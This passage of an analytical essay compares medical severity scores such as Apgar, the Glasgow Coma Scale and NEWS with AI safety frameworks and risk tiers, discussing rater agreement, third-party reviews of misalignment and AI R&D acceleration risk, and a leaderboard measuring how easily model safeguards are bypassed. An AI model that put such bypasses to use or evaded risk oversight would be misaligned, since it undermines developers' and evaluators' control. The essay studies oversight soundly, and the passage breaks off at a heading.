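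The Apgar score gave doctors and nurses a reason to examine newborns. Richard Smiley, an anesthesiologist at Apgar's old hospital, says in NewYork-Presbyterian's *It Happened Here* that once they had to assign a score, they also had to do something to improve it. They could score a baby with their eyes, their hands and a clock. Teachers later renamed the five signs Appearance, Pulse, Grimace, Activity and Respiration, so that the initials spell Apgar.

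Color was a known weak point of the score from the start. Observers disagreed about it more than about any other sign, and hardly any baby was pink all over after one minute. Apgar kept it because a blue baby with a good heartbeat and good breathing was probably recovering, which was useful to know, and because a disagreement over one point hardly affected the large group differences she was looking for. For example, babies delivered by cesarean section averaged 8.0 if the mother had spinal anesthesia and 5.0 if she had general anesthesia.

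The Collaborative Perinatal Study then helped the score spread. From 1959 to 1965 it enrolled more than 17,000 babies at 12 leading American hospitals, and its staff recorded Apgar scores along with many other facts about each birth. Low scores were linked to death and neurological damage. The five-minute score predicted these better, so the one-minute score began to look unnecessary. Apgar objected that a one-minute score *should* predict badly if it works, because staff rescue the babies who score low, and hospitals kept both scores.

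After visiting many hospitals, Apgar also concluded that the person delivering the baby should not do the scoring, because that person was "invariably emotionally involved" in the outcome.

### The Glasgow Coma Scale

Doctors already had many coma scales in 1974 but didn't use them consistently. In the University of Glasgow's *The Glasgow Coma Scale at 50* (2024), Graham Teasdale attributes the success of his own scale mainly to nurses. He discussed it with them on the ward, tried different approaches and used their feedback, because they would make most of the observations. The scale needed no equipment, and nurses recorded it on the bedside chart they already used for pulse and blood pressure.

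The Glasgow Coma Scale spread beyond neurosurgery through training. In 1980 the American College of Surgeons adopted Advanced Trauma Life Support, a course on treating injured patients that later taught the scale to doctors in many countries. An emergency doctor could then use it to describe a patient over the phone to a neurosurgeon in another city. The scale also spread as part of other scores. Hospitals that adopted APACHE II, for example, had to record it.

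By 2014 the scale had replaced dozens of other methods and was in use in more than 80 countries, according to the University of Glasgow's *40 years of the Glasgow Coma Scale*. These figures come from the university where the scale was developed and are probably not very exact, since the university counted translations into 60 languages in 2014 but only 45 in 2024.

### The National Early Warning Score

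An early warning score turns routine measurements such as pulse and temperature into a number, so that staff notice when a patient on an ordinary ward is getting worse. British hospitals began using such scores in the 1990s, but many had their own version. A nurse who changed jobs might have to learn a new one, and the same patient could score differently in two hospitals.

The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for hospital doctors, decided to replace all the existing early warning scores with a single national one. Bryan Williams, who led the work, wrote in its report *National Early Warning Score (NEWS)* (2012) that colleagues were proud of the scores they had developed and sometimes firmly attached to them. He cared less about finding the best score than about "everybody using the same system".

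NEWS gives 0 to 3 points to each of six measurements hospitals already took: breathing rate, oxygen in the blood, temperature, blood pressure, pulse and level of consciousness. A patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more points. Suppose a woman takes 22 breaths a minute (2 points), has an oxygen level of 95% (1), a temperature of 38.4°C (1) and a pulse of 104 (1), and is otherwise normal. Her score is 5, and the College recommends how to respond to that score.

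| Total | Who responds | How often staff repeat the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody | At least every 12 hours |
| 1 to 4 | A nurse, who decides whether more is necessary | Every 4 to 6 hours |
| 5 or 6, or 3 points for any one measurement | A doctor or specially trained nurse, urgently | At least every hour |
| 7 or more | A team with critical-care skills, as an emergency | Continuously |

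NEWS is more like an AI safety framework than the Apgar score is, because the Royal College of Physicians chose a response to each score level in advance.

The College made NEWS easy to adopt. Hospitals could use the charts for free if they printed them in color and changed nothing, and staff could take an online course. The College also had evidence that the score worked. On a large set of records from Portsmouth, NEWS ranked patients by their risk of dying as well as the best existing scores, and better than the others. *The National Early Warning Score* (Williams, 2024) reports that one such comparison included 33 other scores.

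A survey cited in Sookee and Spencer's *Update on roll-out of the National Early Warning Score 2* (2018) found that about 75% of the trusts that run England's general hospitals were using NEWS by early 2018. NHS Improvement (2018), which then oversaw these trusts, reported that about two-thirds of healthcare providers used it, while the rest used adapted versions or their own scores. Digital Health's *Observations and vital signs* reports that all six hospitals in the West of England had different scores until a local health network pushed them to agree, and that they had a common one within a year.

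Then the National Health Service made the score compulsory. In April 2018 NHS Improvement issued a safety alert instructing hospital and ambulance trusts to appoint a "champion" for an updated version, NEWS2, give a committee responsibility for it and plan for full adoption by March 2019. A payment scheme tied funding to the change. According to Williams, 95% of acute hospitals and every ambulance service now use NEWS.

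NHS Improvement's alert also described how a score can fail. One patient scored 8 at two in the afternoon, and nobody recorded a review. At half past four the score was 2, which included 0 points for urine even though nobody had recorded the amount. Staff recorded nothing more until the patient's heart stopped that evening.

### Was it simplicity?

The Apgar score, the Glasgow Coma Scale and NEWS are all simple, but simplicity may not be why they succeeded. Most of the early warning scores that hospitals gave up for NEWS were simple too, and APACHE III, one of Wyatt and Altman's two success stories, is even more complicated than APACHE II.

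The same simple tool can also be widely used in one country and much less in another. Emergency doctors use the Ottawa ankle rules to decide which injured ankles need an X-ray, by pressing on a few spots and checking whether the patient can take four steps. In a survey that Ian Graham and his colleagues published in 2001, most emergency doctors in Canada and Britain said they used the rules regularly, but only a minority in the United States did. The examination is no harder to do in the United States, so the difference must have another cause, perhaps local training or fear of lawsuits.

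Compulsion explains some of the success of NEWS, though probably not most of it. If use rose from 75% of hospital trusts to 95%, the order and the money can account for at most 20 of the 95 points. The order may have done more to keep hospitals on the same version, since it moved them to NEWS2 at about the same time. The NHS only recommended NEWS to family doctors, and many were reluctant to use it. They also see far fewer patients who are about to collapse, so they may have needed it less.

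Children's wards are perhaps a better comparison. NEWS is unsuitable for patients under 16, and in 2018 there was no national score for children, even after years of local invention. Sookee and Spencer describe a situation much like that for adults before 2012, with many local charts, confusion among staff who moved between hospitals, and some areas with no system at all.

Simplicity seems to be nearly a requirement for a score that nurses must calculate many times a day, but it doesn't explain why one simple score spreads and another doesn't. The three that spread were all added to a form that someone already had to fill in, such as a birth record or a bedside chart, and each had an organization that trained people to use it. Three successes are too few to prove that the forms and training caused the spread, especially without records of scores that had the same support and failed.

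### How safety frameworks spread

AI safety frameworks spread faster than any of these scores. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks with thresholds above which they would consider a risk intolerable. By 2025, nine more companies had published frameworks, bringing the total to twelve. According to GovAI, many of them modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

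Imitation and a public promise were therefore enough to spread the format, much as NEWS reached most hospitals before anyone had to use it. But hospitals that adopted NEWS used its items and cut-offs, while AI companies mainly copied the outline. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared five of the longest-standing frameworks with international risk management standards and found that frameworks increasingly share a general structure but often differ in terminology, procedures and implementation.

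Governments then began to write frameworks into law. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. GovAI lists New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, as another law that builds on the companies' frameworks.

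The NHS told hospitals which score to use, whereas these AI laws require developers to have a framework but largely let them define their own levels. If the NHS had taken that approach, it would have required every hospital to have an early warning score but let each design its own, which is close to the situation the Royal College of Physicians set out to end. The laws have also added to the variety of frameworks, since Anthropic and OpenAI each now have a separate one for meeting their legal obligations.

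### What developers gained and outsiders lost

AI developers saved a lot of time by not having to agree on shared risk levels. The nursing representatives who joined the NEWS group in 2009 wondered at first whether it would ever settle on a single score, and the group didn't publish one until 2012. An AI company that had waited three years for its competitors to agree on the meaning of "Critical" would have released several generations of models in that time.

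Having its own definitions also lets a company change them quickly. The College published NEWS in 2012 and revised it in 2017, a pace that would be far too slow for AI. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Reaching it would have obliged Anthropic to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic kept only a higher threshold, for a doubling in the speed of AI progress, and turned the written explanation into a recommendation for the whole industry. It may have had good reasons, since a threshold is useless once it no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. But Anthropic didn't need other companies to agree to the change, as it would have with a shared scale.

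Outsiders can no longer compare risk levels across developers' frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that developers tie each threshold to the severity and likelihood of harm, so that people can tell which levels correspond. Without that link, a regulator who reads twelve frameworks has to learn a separate scale for each.

It is also hard to check whether a company has kept its word. Stelling and colleagues, most of them from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 51% overall, but only 28% in the section on how much risk a company accepts and how it turns that into thresholds. That section most resembles a severity score. In it, companies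 often used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development.

These percentages need some caution, because the criteria follow an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers. The weights reflect the researchers' judgment, since no one has data on which framework prevents the most harm. They scored what companies had written down, which may be better or worse than what they do in practice. New frameworks were also bound to look poor beside those of industries with decades of experience. But vague wording is a problem whatever the exact score, and California's fines could make it worse. If a company can be fined for breaking its own promises, its lawyers will probably advise it to promise less.

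Each developer also chooses who assigns its tiers. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive make the final decision on some safeguards. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, and Google has a safety council. All of them work for the company that built the model. Apgar saw a similar problem in the delivery room, and didn't trust even a well-meaning obstetrician to score a baby he had just delivered.

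One can defend the current variety of AI risk scales as a stage that medicine also went through. The College could compare NEWS with so many other scores only because hospitals had spent years inventing them, and AI companies have been developing theirs for barely three. But the College also had records of which patients died. Without comparable records for AI, more years of separate scales may not show which one is best.

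Williams's main argument for NEWS, however, was that a common score would be worth having even if it was only about as good as its rivals, because staff could train on it once and understand each other everywhere. That argument applies to AI even without data on catastrophes. But if a shared scale sets a cut-off too high, every company that follows it will make the same mistake.

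## Agreement studies: whether different raters give the same score

A shared score helps hospital staff understand each other only if two nurses who examine the same patient give similar scores. Researchers have tested this for many clinical scores, but apparently not for AI risk tiers. Outside reviews of Anthropic's models do give a first impression of where two careful assessors may differ.

### Agreement beyond chance

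The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960. Suppose two raters each label the same 100 cases High or not High.

| | Second rater says High | Second rater says not High |
|---|---|---|
| First rater says High | 20 | 10 |
| First rater says not High | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 cases, so their raw agreement is 0.80. But each of them says High 30% of the time. Two people doing that at random would both say High in 9% of cases (0.3 × 0.3) and both say not High in 49% (0.7 × 0.7), so chance alone would produce an agreement of 0.58. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

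kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often call values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed these labels in 1977 and admitted that the divisions were arbitrary.

If one label is rare, kappa can be low even though the raters nearly always agree. Suppose two raters score 100 cases. Both call 2 cases High and 88 not High, and each rater alone calls 5 of the other 10 High. Their raw agreement is 0.90, but kappa is only 0.23, and they agree on only 2 of the 12 cases that at least one of them calls High. Very few AI models are Critical, so two evaluators could agree about nearly every model and still disagree about most of the dangerous ones.

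### Newborns on video

Apgar thought people used her score very consistently. She wrote that when two or more people scored a baby independently, their scores differed from the agreed score by at most one point.

In 2006 Colm O'Donnell and his colleagues showed observers video recordings of newborns and asked them for five-minute Apgar scores. The observers' scores differed by an average of 2.4 points from those that delivery-room staff had given the same babies, enough to turn a reassuring 8 into a worrying 5 or 6. The observers also disagreed with one another about every sign except heart rate.

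Bashambu and colleagues ran a similar study with premature babies in 2012. *Enhanced Monitoring of the Preterm Infant during Stabilization in the Delivery Room* (Finn, Boylan and colleagues, 2016) concludes from the newer research that raters agree poorly with each other and with their own earlier scores, especially when the baby is premature or on a ventilator.

Scoring from video probably makes agreement look somewhat worse than it is, because someone watching a recording can't lift the baby's arm to feel its muscle tone. But for ventilated babies, the disagreement comes from the scoring rules. If a machine moves a baby's chest regularly, one doctor may give 2 points for breathing and another may give none, since the baby isn't breathing on its own. Rüdiger and colleagues note that doctors have no general agreement on how to score babies who are receiving treatment. Evaluators of an AI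 model will have the same problem unless they know whether to rate it with or without its safeguards.

Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because kappa will be high if most raters make the same mistake. Raters agree more on heart rate than on any other sign, but Finn and colleagues describe a simulation in which almost two-thirds of healthcare staff failed to recognize a heart rate below 60. This mistake wouldn't change the Apgar score, which gives 1 point for any heart rate below 100, but it could delay treatment for a baby who needs active resuscitation.

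*A comparative analysis of APGAR score and the gold standard* (Njie, Nyandiko and colleagues, 2023) measured accuracy directly at a hospital in Kenya. It compared the five-minute scores of 102 babies with a diagnosis of asphyxia, a dangerous lack of oxygen at birth. The diagnosis required very acidic umbilical cord blood and either seizures or abnormal muscle tone. Of the 21 babies with asphyxia, 15 had scored below 7, as had 9 of the 81 without it. Muscle tone is also one of the five signs in the Apgar score, so the comparison probably makes the score look slightly more accurate than it was.

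### Two doctors and one coma patient

In 2004 Michelle Gill and her colleagues published a study in which two emergency doctors independently assessed the same patients within five minutes of each other. All 116 patients were less than fully alert.

| Part of the Glasgow Coma Scale | Patients to whom both doctors gave the same score |
|---|---|
| Eye opening | 74% |
| Speech | 55% |
| Movement | 72% |
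| Total | 32% |

Agreement on the total was so low because disagreements about the three parts accumulate. If those disagreements were independent, two doctors would match on all three parts only 29% of the time (0.74 × 0.55 × 0.72). Occasionally they also reach the same total with different part scores, when one gives a point more for speech and the other a point more for movement.

Reith and colleagues came to a more favorable conclusion in a 2016 review of 52 studies of the scale's reliability. In the seven studies they considered good, 85% of the kappas were at least 0.6. The 27 studies they considered poor tended to find less agreement.

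The two results conflict less than they seem to. Gill's 32% counts only exact matches on a scale with 13 possible totals, and her sample left out fully alert patients, who are the easiest to score. The doctors in her study also ranked the patients in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.86. That is quite good for comparing large groups, but less reassuring for a patient whom one doctor scores 8 and the other 9, since the decision to insert a breathing tube may depend on that point.

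### Choosing a class

The physical status classification of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) is probably the clinical scale most like an AI risk tier. Before an operation, a doctor puts the patient in a class from I (healthy) to V (not expected to survive without the operation). A further class is for brain-dead organ donors. The doctor chooses the class that fits best from short definitions, such as "mild systemic disease" for class II and "severe systemic disease" for class III, rather than adding up points. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group similarly compares a model with the written definitions of High and Critical.

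Ashwin Sankar and his colleagues studied 10,864 surgical patients in Toronto who received an ASA class twice, once at a clinic before the operation and again in the operating room. The two classes matched for 67% of patients and were at most one class apart for 98.6%. Nearly nine in ten patients were in class II or III, which differ only in whether the patient's disease is "mild" or "severe".

Sankar's group reported a kappa of 0.61. The simple formula gives only about 0.45 for these figures, so they presumably used a version that counts near misses as partial agreement. That makes sense for a study that compares groups of patients, but it would be misleading for AI tiers if the neighboring levels were "release now" and "add safeguards first", because confusing those two levels is the error that matters.

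The operating-room doctors may also have seen the earlier class in the patient's records, which would make the agreement look better than it was. On the other hand, some patients' health may have changed between the two assessments.

The largest study of this kind of judgment, by Dana Sax and her colleagues (2023), covered about 5.3 million emergency department visits at 21 hospitals in Northern California. Nurses in the United States commonly sort arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs immediate lifesaving treatment) to 5 (needs nothing beyond an examination). As part of this, they predict how many kinds of tests and treatment each patient will need. Sax and her colleagues used the visit records to work out which level each patient should have had.

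They concluded that the nurses had chosen the wrong level in 32.2% of visits. The level was too urgent in 28.9% of all visits and not urgent enough in 3.3%. Among patients who turned out to need treatment to stabilize a life-threatening condition, the nurses had placed only 65.9% in the two most urgent levels.

Sax's study measured accuracy, not agreement, because each comparison included only one nurse's decision. The "right" answer also depended on what doctors did later, which the nurse could only guess. Nurses overestimated urgency almost nine times as often as they underestimated it, which may be sensible, because missing a heart attack is much worse than examining a sprained wrist too early. OpenAI is similarly cautious when it treats a model as High because it can't rule out that rating. But caution can reduce agreement, because two evaluators with the same evidence may need different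 amounts of reassurance before they rule something out.

### What helps raters agree

Giving raters the written rules while they score is the best-supported way to improve agreement. In a trial published in 2015 by Amanda Feldman and her colleagues, 178 ambulance workers each scored a written case on the Glasgow Coma Scale, and a randomly selected group received a printed scoring aid. Of those with the aid, 57% gave the same total as the experts, compared with 25% of those without it. The workers used the scale in their jobs, so many of them must have been relying on an imperfect memory of it.

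Njie and colleagues similarly found in Kenya that the odds of a wrong classification were about 56 times as high when the scorer had no access to an Apgar chart. That estimate is very uncertain (the plausible range is 13 to 322) because it is based on just 15 mistakes. Although 51 of the 64 staff members had a chart within reach, only 24 felt the need to look at it before scoring.

Examples help too. In 2014 the ASA added examples to its definitions, showing, for instance, which class usually fits a patient with poorly controlled diabetes. David Hurwitz and his colleagues asked nearly 900 clinicians to classify ten invented patients, first with the definitions alone and then with the examples as well. Both anesthesia staff and other clinicians classified more patients correctly the second time, though seeing the same ten cases again may have helped a little.

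Training raters is the most common recommendation, but the evidence for it is weaker. Reith and colleagues list training as one of the factors that may affect how well raters agree on the Glasgow scale, along with how conscious the patient is and how the rater tries to get a response.

Reporting items separately also shows where raters disagree, although it didn't make Gill's doctors agree any more about speech. If one doctor reports "eyes 3, speech 4, movement 6" and another reports "eyes 3, speech 3, movement 6", a reader can see that they disagree about speech, and can go and talk to the patient. The totals, 13 and 12, don't show which item they disagree about.

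Sometimes the best remedy for disagreement between raters is to replace their judgment with a measurement. Finn and colleagues cite research showing that clinicians vary widely in how they judge a newborn's color. Delivery rooms now clip a sensor to premature babies to measure the oxygen in their blood.

AI developers could try most of this with little effort. OpenAI's definition of High in cybersecurity refers to "reasonably" well-defended targets, and a page of worked examples would show evaluators what counts as reasonable. Automated tests are the counterpart of the oxygen sensor. They remove much of the disagreement about what a model did on a task, but evaluators can still disagree about what the result means.

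### Near the cut-off

Errors in a score matter most near a cut-off. The table shows how often a rater would put a case on the wrong side of the cut-off, and how often two independent raters would put it on different sides. It assumes that each rater's errors follow a bell curve. The typical size of these errors is called the standard error.

| Distance of the true value from the cut-off | One rater gets the side wrong | Two raters disagree about the side |
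|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard errors | 31% | 43% |
| 1 standard error | 16% | 27% |
| 1.5 standard errors | 7% | 12% |
| 2 standard errors | 2% | 4% |

Averaging several ratings helps a lot if the errors are independent. The average of four raters has half the standard error of one, so a case that was one standard error from the cutoff is now two away, and the chance of misplacing it falls from 16% to about 2%. But if four evaluators all read the same test results from one developer, an error in those results will affect all four ratings, and averaging won't remove it.

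This is a fairly small problem in most delivery rooms, because most babies score well above the cut-off. The median five-minute score in the Kenyan study was 9, two points above it. But each new frontier model tends to be more capable than the last, so a developer will sooner or later have one close to any threshold it has set. People will also want to know that model's tier the most.

### Two assessors and one company

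No published study appears to have given several independent raters the same evidence about an AI model and counted how often they chose the same tier. The closest equivalent is METR's series of reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports. METR read Anthropic's conclusions before reaching its own, like a second doctor who reads the first doctor's notes before scoring a patient, which should make the two more likely to agree.

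In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, would cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, and criticized a survey of Anthropic's staff used as part of the evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument relied substantially on unpublished internal tests, monitoring and survey data. METR had seen some of this material through other work with Anthropic, but other outsiders had not.

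In its next risk report, from August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It added that the evidence could still support "very low", so even a single rater was unsure which of two neighboring labels to choose. In October, METR published a review of that rating, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training.

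Two evaluators may both place a model in the low-risk tier, one because the model is weak and the other because its safeguards are good. A kappa based on the final tiers would count this as agreement. But if the next model is more capable, the first evaluator might raise the rating while the second does not. A study that recorded only tiers would not show that the evaluators could disagree later.

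The November review concerned automated research again, but METR had much better access this time. Its team spent 11 weeks on the review, examined internal data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

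The disputed number was very close to a cut-off. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

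An estimated speed-up of 1.97 is too close to 2 for anyone to say reliably which side the true value is on. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.3, for illustration, there would be about a 46% chance that the true value was above 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right. Two honest assessors could easily have given opposite answers to the yes-or-no question while agreeing almost exactly about the speed-up.

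The actual uncertainty is probably larger. METR's headline estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Lorica reports that the speedup ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4x if other companies' models are included. Brinsa writes that "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought a doubling likely, so the team was apparently not unanimous.

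Raters may also disagree because they have access to different data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Adding the internal models makes that view hard to defend. An outside rater and an inside rater could therefore reach different conclusions with the same method.

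Other researchers can't settle the question by repeating the analysis. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

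### From staff productivity to overall progress

Some of the disagreement comes from having to convert one measure into another, which Apgar scoring doesn't require. Anthropic defines its threshold by how fast AI progresses overall, but part of the evidence is about how much faster its researchers work. Making researchers twice as fast doesn't double progress, because they also need computing power, so someone has to estimate how much faster they would need to be to meet the threshold.

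In July 2026, a researcher at METR guessed that progress would double when researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about 5 times and contrasts it with two other estimates.

| Whose estimate | How much faster researchers must be for progress to double |
|---|---|
| A researcher at METR | About 3.5 times |
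| Redwood Research | About 5 times |
| The AI Futures Project, as Redwood understands its model | About 8 times |
| Anthropic, as Redwood understands its claim | About 40 times |

These estimates may define productivity slightly differently, but that alone can't explain the large gaps between them. Suppose a new model makes every researcher four times as productive, and everyone accepts that measurement. The company has crossed its threshold by the first estimate, is close to it by the second, and is nowhere near it by the last. Measuring productivity more carefully wouldn't help these assessors agree, because they disagree about what the measurement implies.

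A developer could reduce this problem by publishing its conversion in advance. An outside evaluator could then challenge the conversion separately from the data, much as Gill's doctors could compare their speech scores without arguing about the total.

### How hard the evaluator tries

A patient in a coma may move when a doctor presses firmly on a fingernail but not when the doctor presses lightly. That is why Reith and colleagues list the type of stimulus among the factors that may affect agreement on the Glasgow scale. The counterpart for AI models is elicitation. One evaluator may give a model a simple prompt and a few minutes, while another gives it good software tools and thousands of attempts. The second evaluator will usually find more ability in the same model and may put it in a higher tier.

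*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, suggests how much results can depend on the evaluator. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on the safeguards of four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a reliable way around them. The cost differed more than a hundredfold between models, but these estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many ways around the safeguards.

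Keeping the conditions the same makes a comparison between models fairer, but it can't show whether a second evaluator using other attacks would rank the four models in the same order. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* has the same strength and limit because it applies one assessor's approach to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. FAR.AI rated safeguards, which are only part of what decides a tier.

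A proper agreement study would have several evaluators test the same model independently, each with its own elicitation, and also rate a shared set of results. If their ratings matched on the shared results but differed after their own tests, differences in elicitation would be the likely cause. If their ratings differed on both, the definitions would probably need revising.

Agreement is harder to measure for frontier models than for patients because there are so few models. With 100 cases, the kappa of 0.52 in the first example has a margin of error of about 0.19. With ten cases, the margin would be about 0.59, so the true agreement could be anything from chance to nearly perfect. Evaluators could get more cases by rating older models too and by treating each risk area as a separate case. They could also invent sets of test results, as Hurwitz invented patients, though invented results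 are likely to be tidier than real ones.

### Ratings of companies are something else

Several organizations grade AI companies on safety, but these grades don't rate the companies' models. A model may be very dangerous even if its developer has a thorough safety policy, or harmless even if its developer has none. The grades still show how far apart experts can be when they assess the same company.

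Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks but didn't measure agreement between raters. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed everything. The team then revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This is a reasonable way to produce a single set of scores, but readers can't see how much the researchers disagreed at first. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, so someone else could rescore the same documents and compare.

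Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) averages the grades of seven experts, who graded nine companies on up to six subjects each, with no fixed weights for the individual indicators. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one expert's opinion. But the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a company's C means that every expert gave it a C or that some gave it an A and others an F.

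Both sets of ratings put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they order Meta and Google DeepMind differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the institute gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+. A third rater, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each group rated. They looked only at written commitments, while the others also considered things like published safety research. That probably explains most of the difference, but the institute's experts also graded safety frameworks separately, using indicators borrowed from Stelling's organization, and Google DeepMind (C) again scored slightly higher than Meta (C−). Both companies had updated their frameworks by then, and a lead of one percentage point is tiny, so the raters may not have disagreed about the documents. The institute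 could use the grades it already has to calculate how well its seven experts agree, and publish the result without revealing who gave which grade.

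## Controlled trials: whether using a score changes what happens

A score can be consistent from doctor to doctor and accurately predict a patient's risk of death without changing her treatment. To find out whether using a score changes anything, researchers need two similar groups, one with the score and one without, and the fairest way to form them is at random. They often randomize whole hospitals or teams of doctors (a cluster trial), because a nurse who has learned a score might also use it when caring for patients in the group without it.

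### Better forecasts, same care

The best-known disappointing trial is SUPPORT, which studied seriously ill adults at five American teaching hospitals. William Knaus, who had developed APACHE II, was one of its researchers. The team first observed 4,301 patients for two years. *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson et al., 1995) reported that only 47% of doctors knew when a patient wanted to avoid resuscitation. Doctors wrote almost half of their "do not resuscitate" orders within two days of death.

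The researchers hoped that better forecasts would lead to earlier and more honest conversations. *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* (Knaus, Harrell and colleagues, 1995) described a formula for estimating a patient's chance of surviving the next 180 days. In the trial, randomly chosen groups of doctors received these estimates for 2,652 patients, along with forecasts of disability and the likely outcome of resuscitation. A specially trained nurse also talked with patients, families and staff about what each patient wanted. The doctors of another 2,152 patients provided care as usual.

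The trial found no significant improvement in any of its five targets: the timing of do-not-resuscitate orders, doctors' knowledge of their patients' wishes, days spent in intensive care or unconscious before death, pain, and the use of hospital resources. Doctors' knowledge came closest to a significant improvement, and reported pain was slightly worse if anything. In the group with forecasts, 40% of patients discussed resuscitation with a doctor, compared with 37% in the other group. The trial was large enough to rule out a big effect on do-not-resuscitate orders, since the plausible range for the adjusted ratio was 0.90 to 1.15.

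*Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention* (Lynn, DeVries and colleagues, 2000) sorted critics' explanations for the failure into eleven groups. Some critics suggested that doctors found the nurses too easy to ignore, that the researchers presented the forecasts badly, or that the program needed more years. Lynn and colleagues examined ten of the eleven and concluded that none adequately explained the failure. Several of them had worked on SUPPORT, so they may have been reluctant to blame how they had carried it out. The eleventh, which they left for a separate paper, was that improving individual decisions may be the wrong way to improve the care of dying patients.

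### A warning score for children

The EPOCH trial tested the Bedside Paediatric Early Warning System, a score much like NEWS but for children. Ten hospitals introduced it, and eleven continued without any severity score. The 21 hospitals were in seven countries and discharged 144,539 patients during the trial.

Parshuram, Dryden-Palmer and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of a pediatric early warning system on all-cause mortality*, reported 1.93 deaths per 1,000 discharges at hospitals with the score and 1.56 at the others. After adjustment for the hospitals' earlier death rates, the odds ratio was 1.01, which means almost no difference. But the plausible range was 0.61 to 1.69, so the score could have reduced deaths by more than a third or increased them by more than two thirds.

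The range is wide because so few children die in hospital. The trial included roughly 250 deaths, and some of those children would have died whatever the staff did. Even before allowing for differences between hospitals, a trial would need about 440,000 patients, three times as many as EPOCH had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth fall in deaths, from 1.6 to 1.28 per 1,000. According to the protocol, *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the researchers chose deaths over other outcomes because deaths are objective and easy to record reliably. The protocol also limited the trial to hospitals with a children's intensive care unit, where staff could already get help quickly.

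The score does seem to have changed what staff did. Late transfers to intensive care, in which the child arrived already dangerously ill, happened 0.50 times per 1,000 patient-days with the score and 0.84 times without it. After adjustment, the reduction was 23%. This result is encouraging but fragile, because when it was expressed as a difference instead of a ratio, the plausible range included no effect. Parshuram told a conference that staff also recorded more vital signs, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. He had helped invent the score and owned shares in a company selling it, which makes his report that it had no effect on deaths more convincing.

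### One rule and one decision

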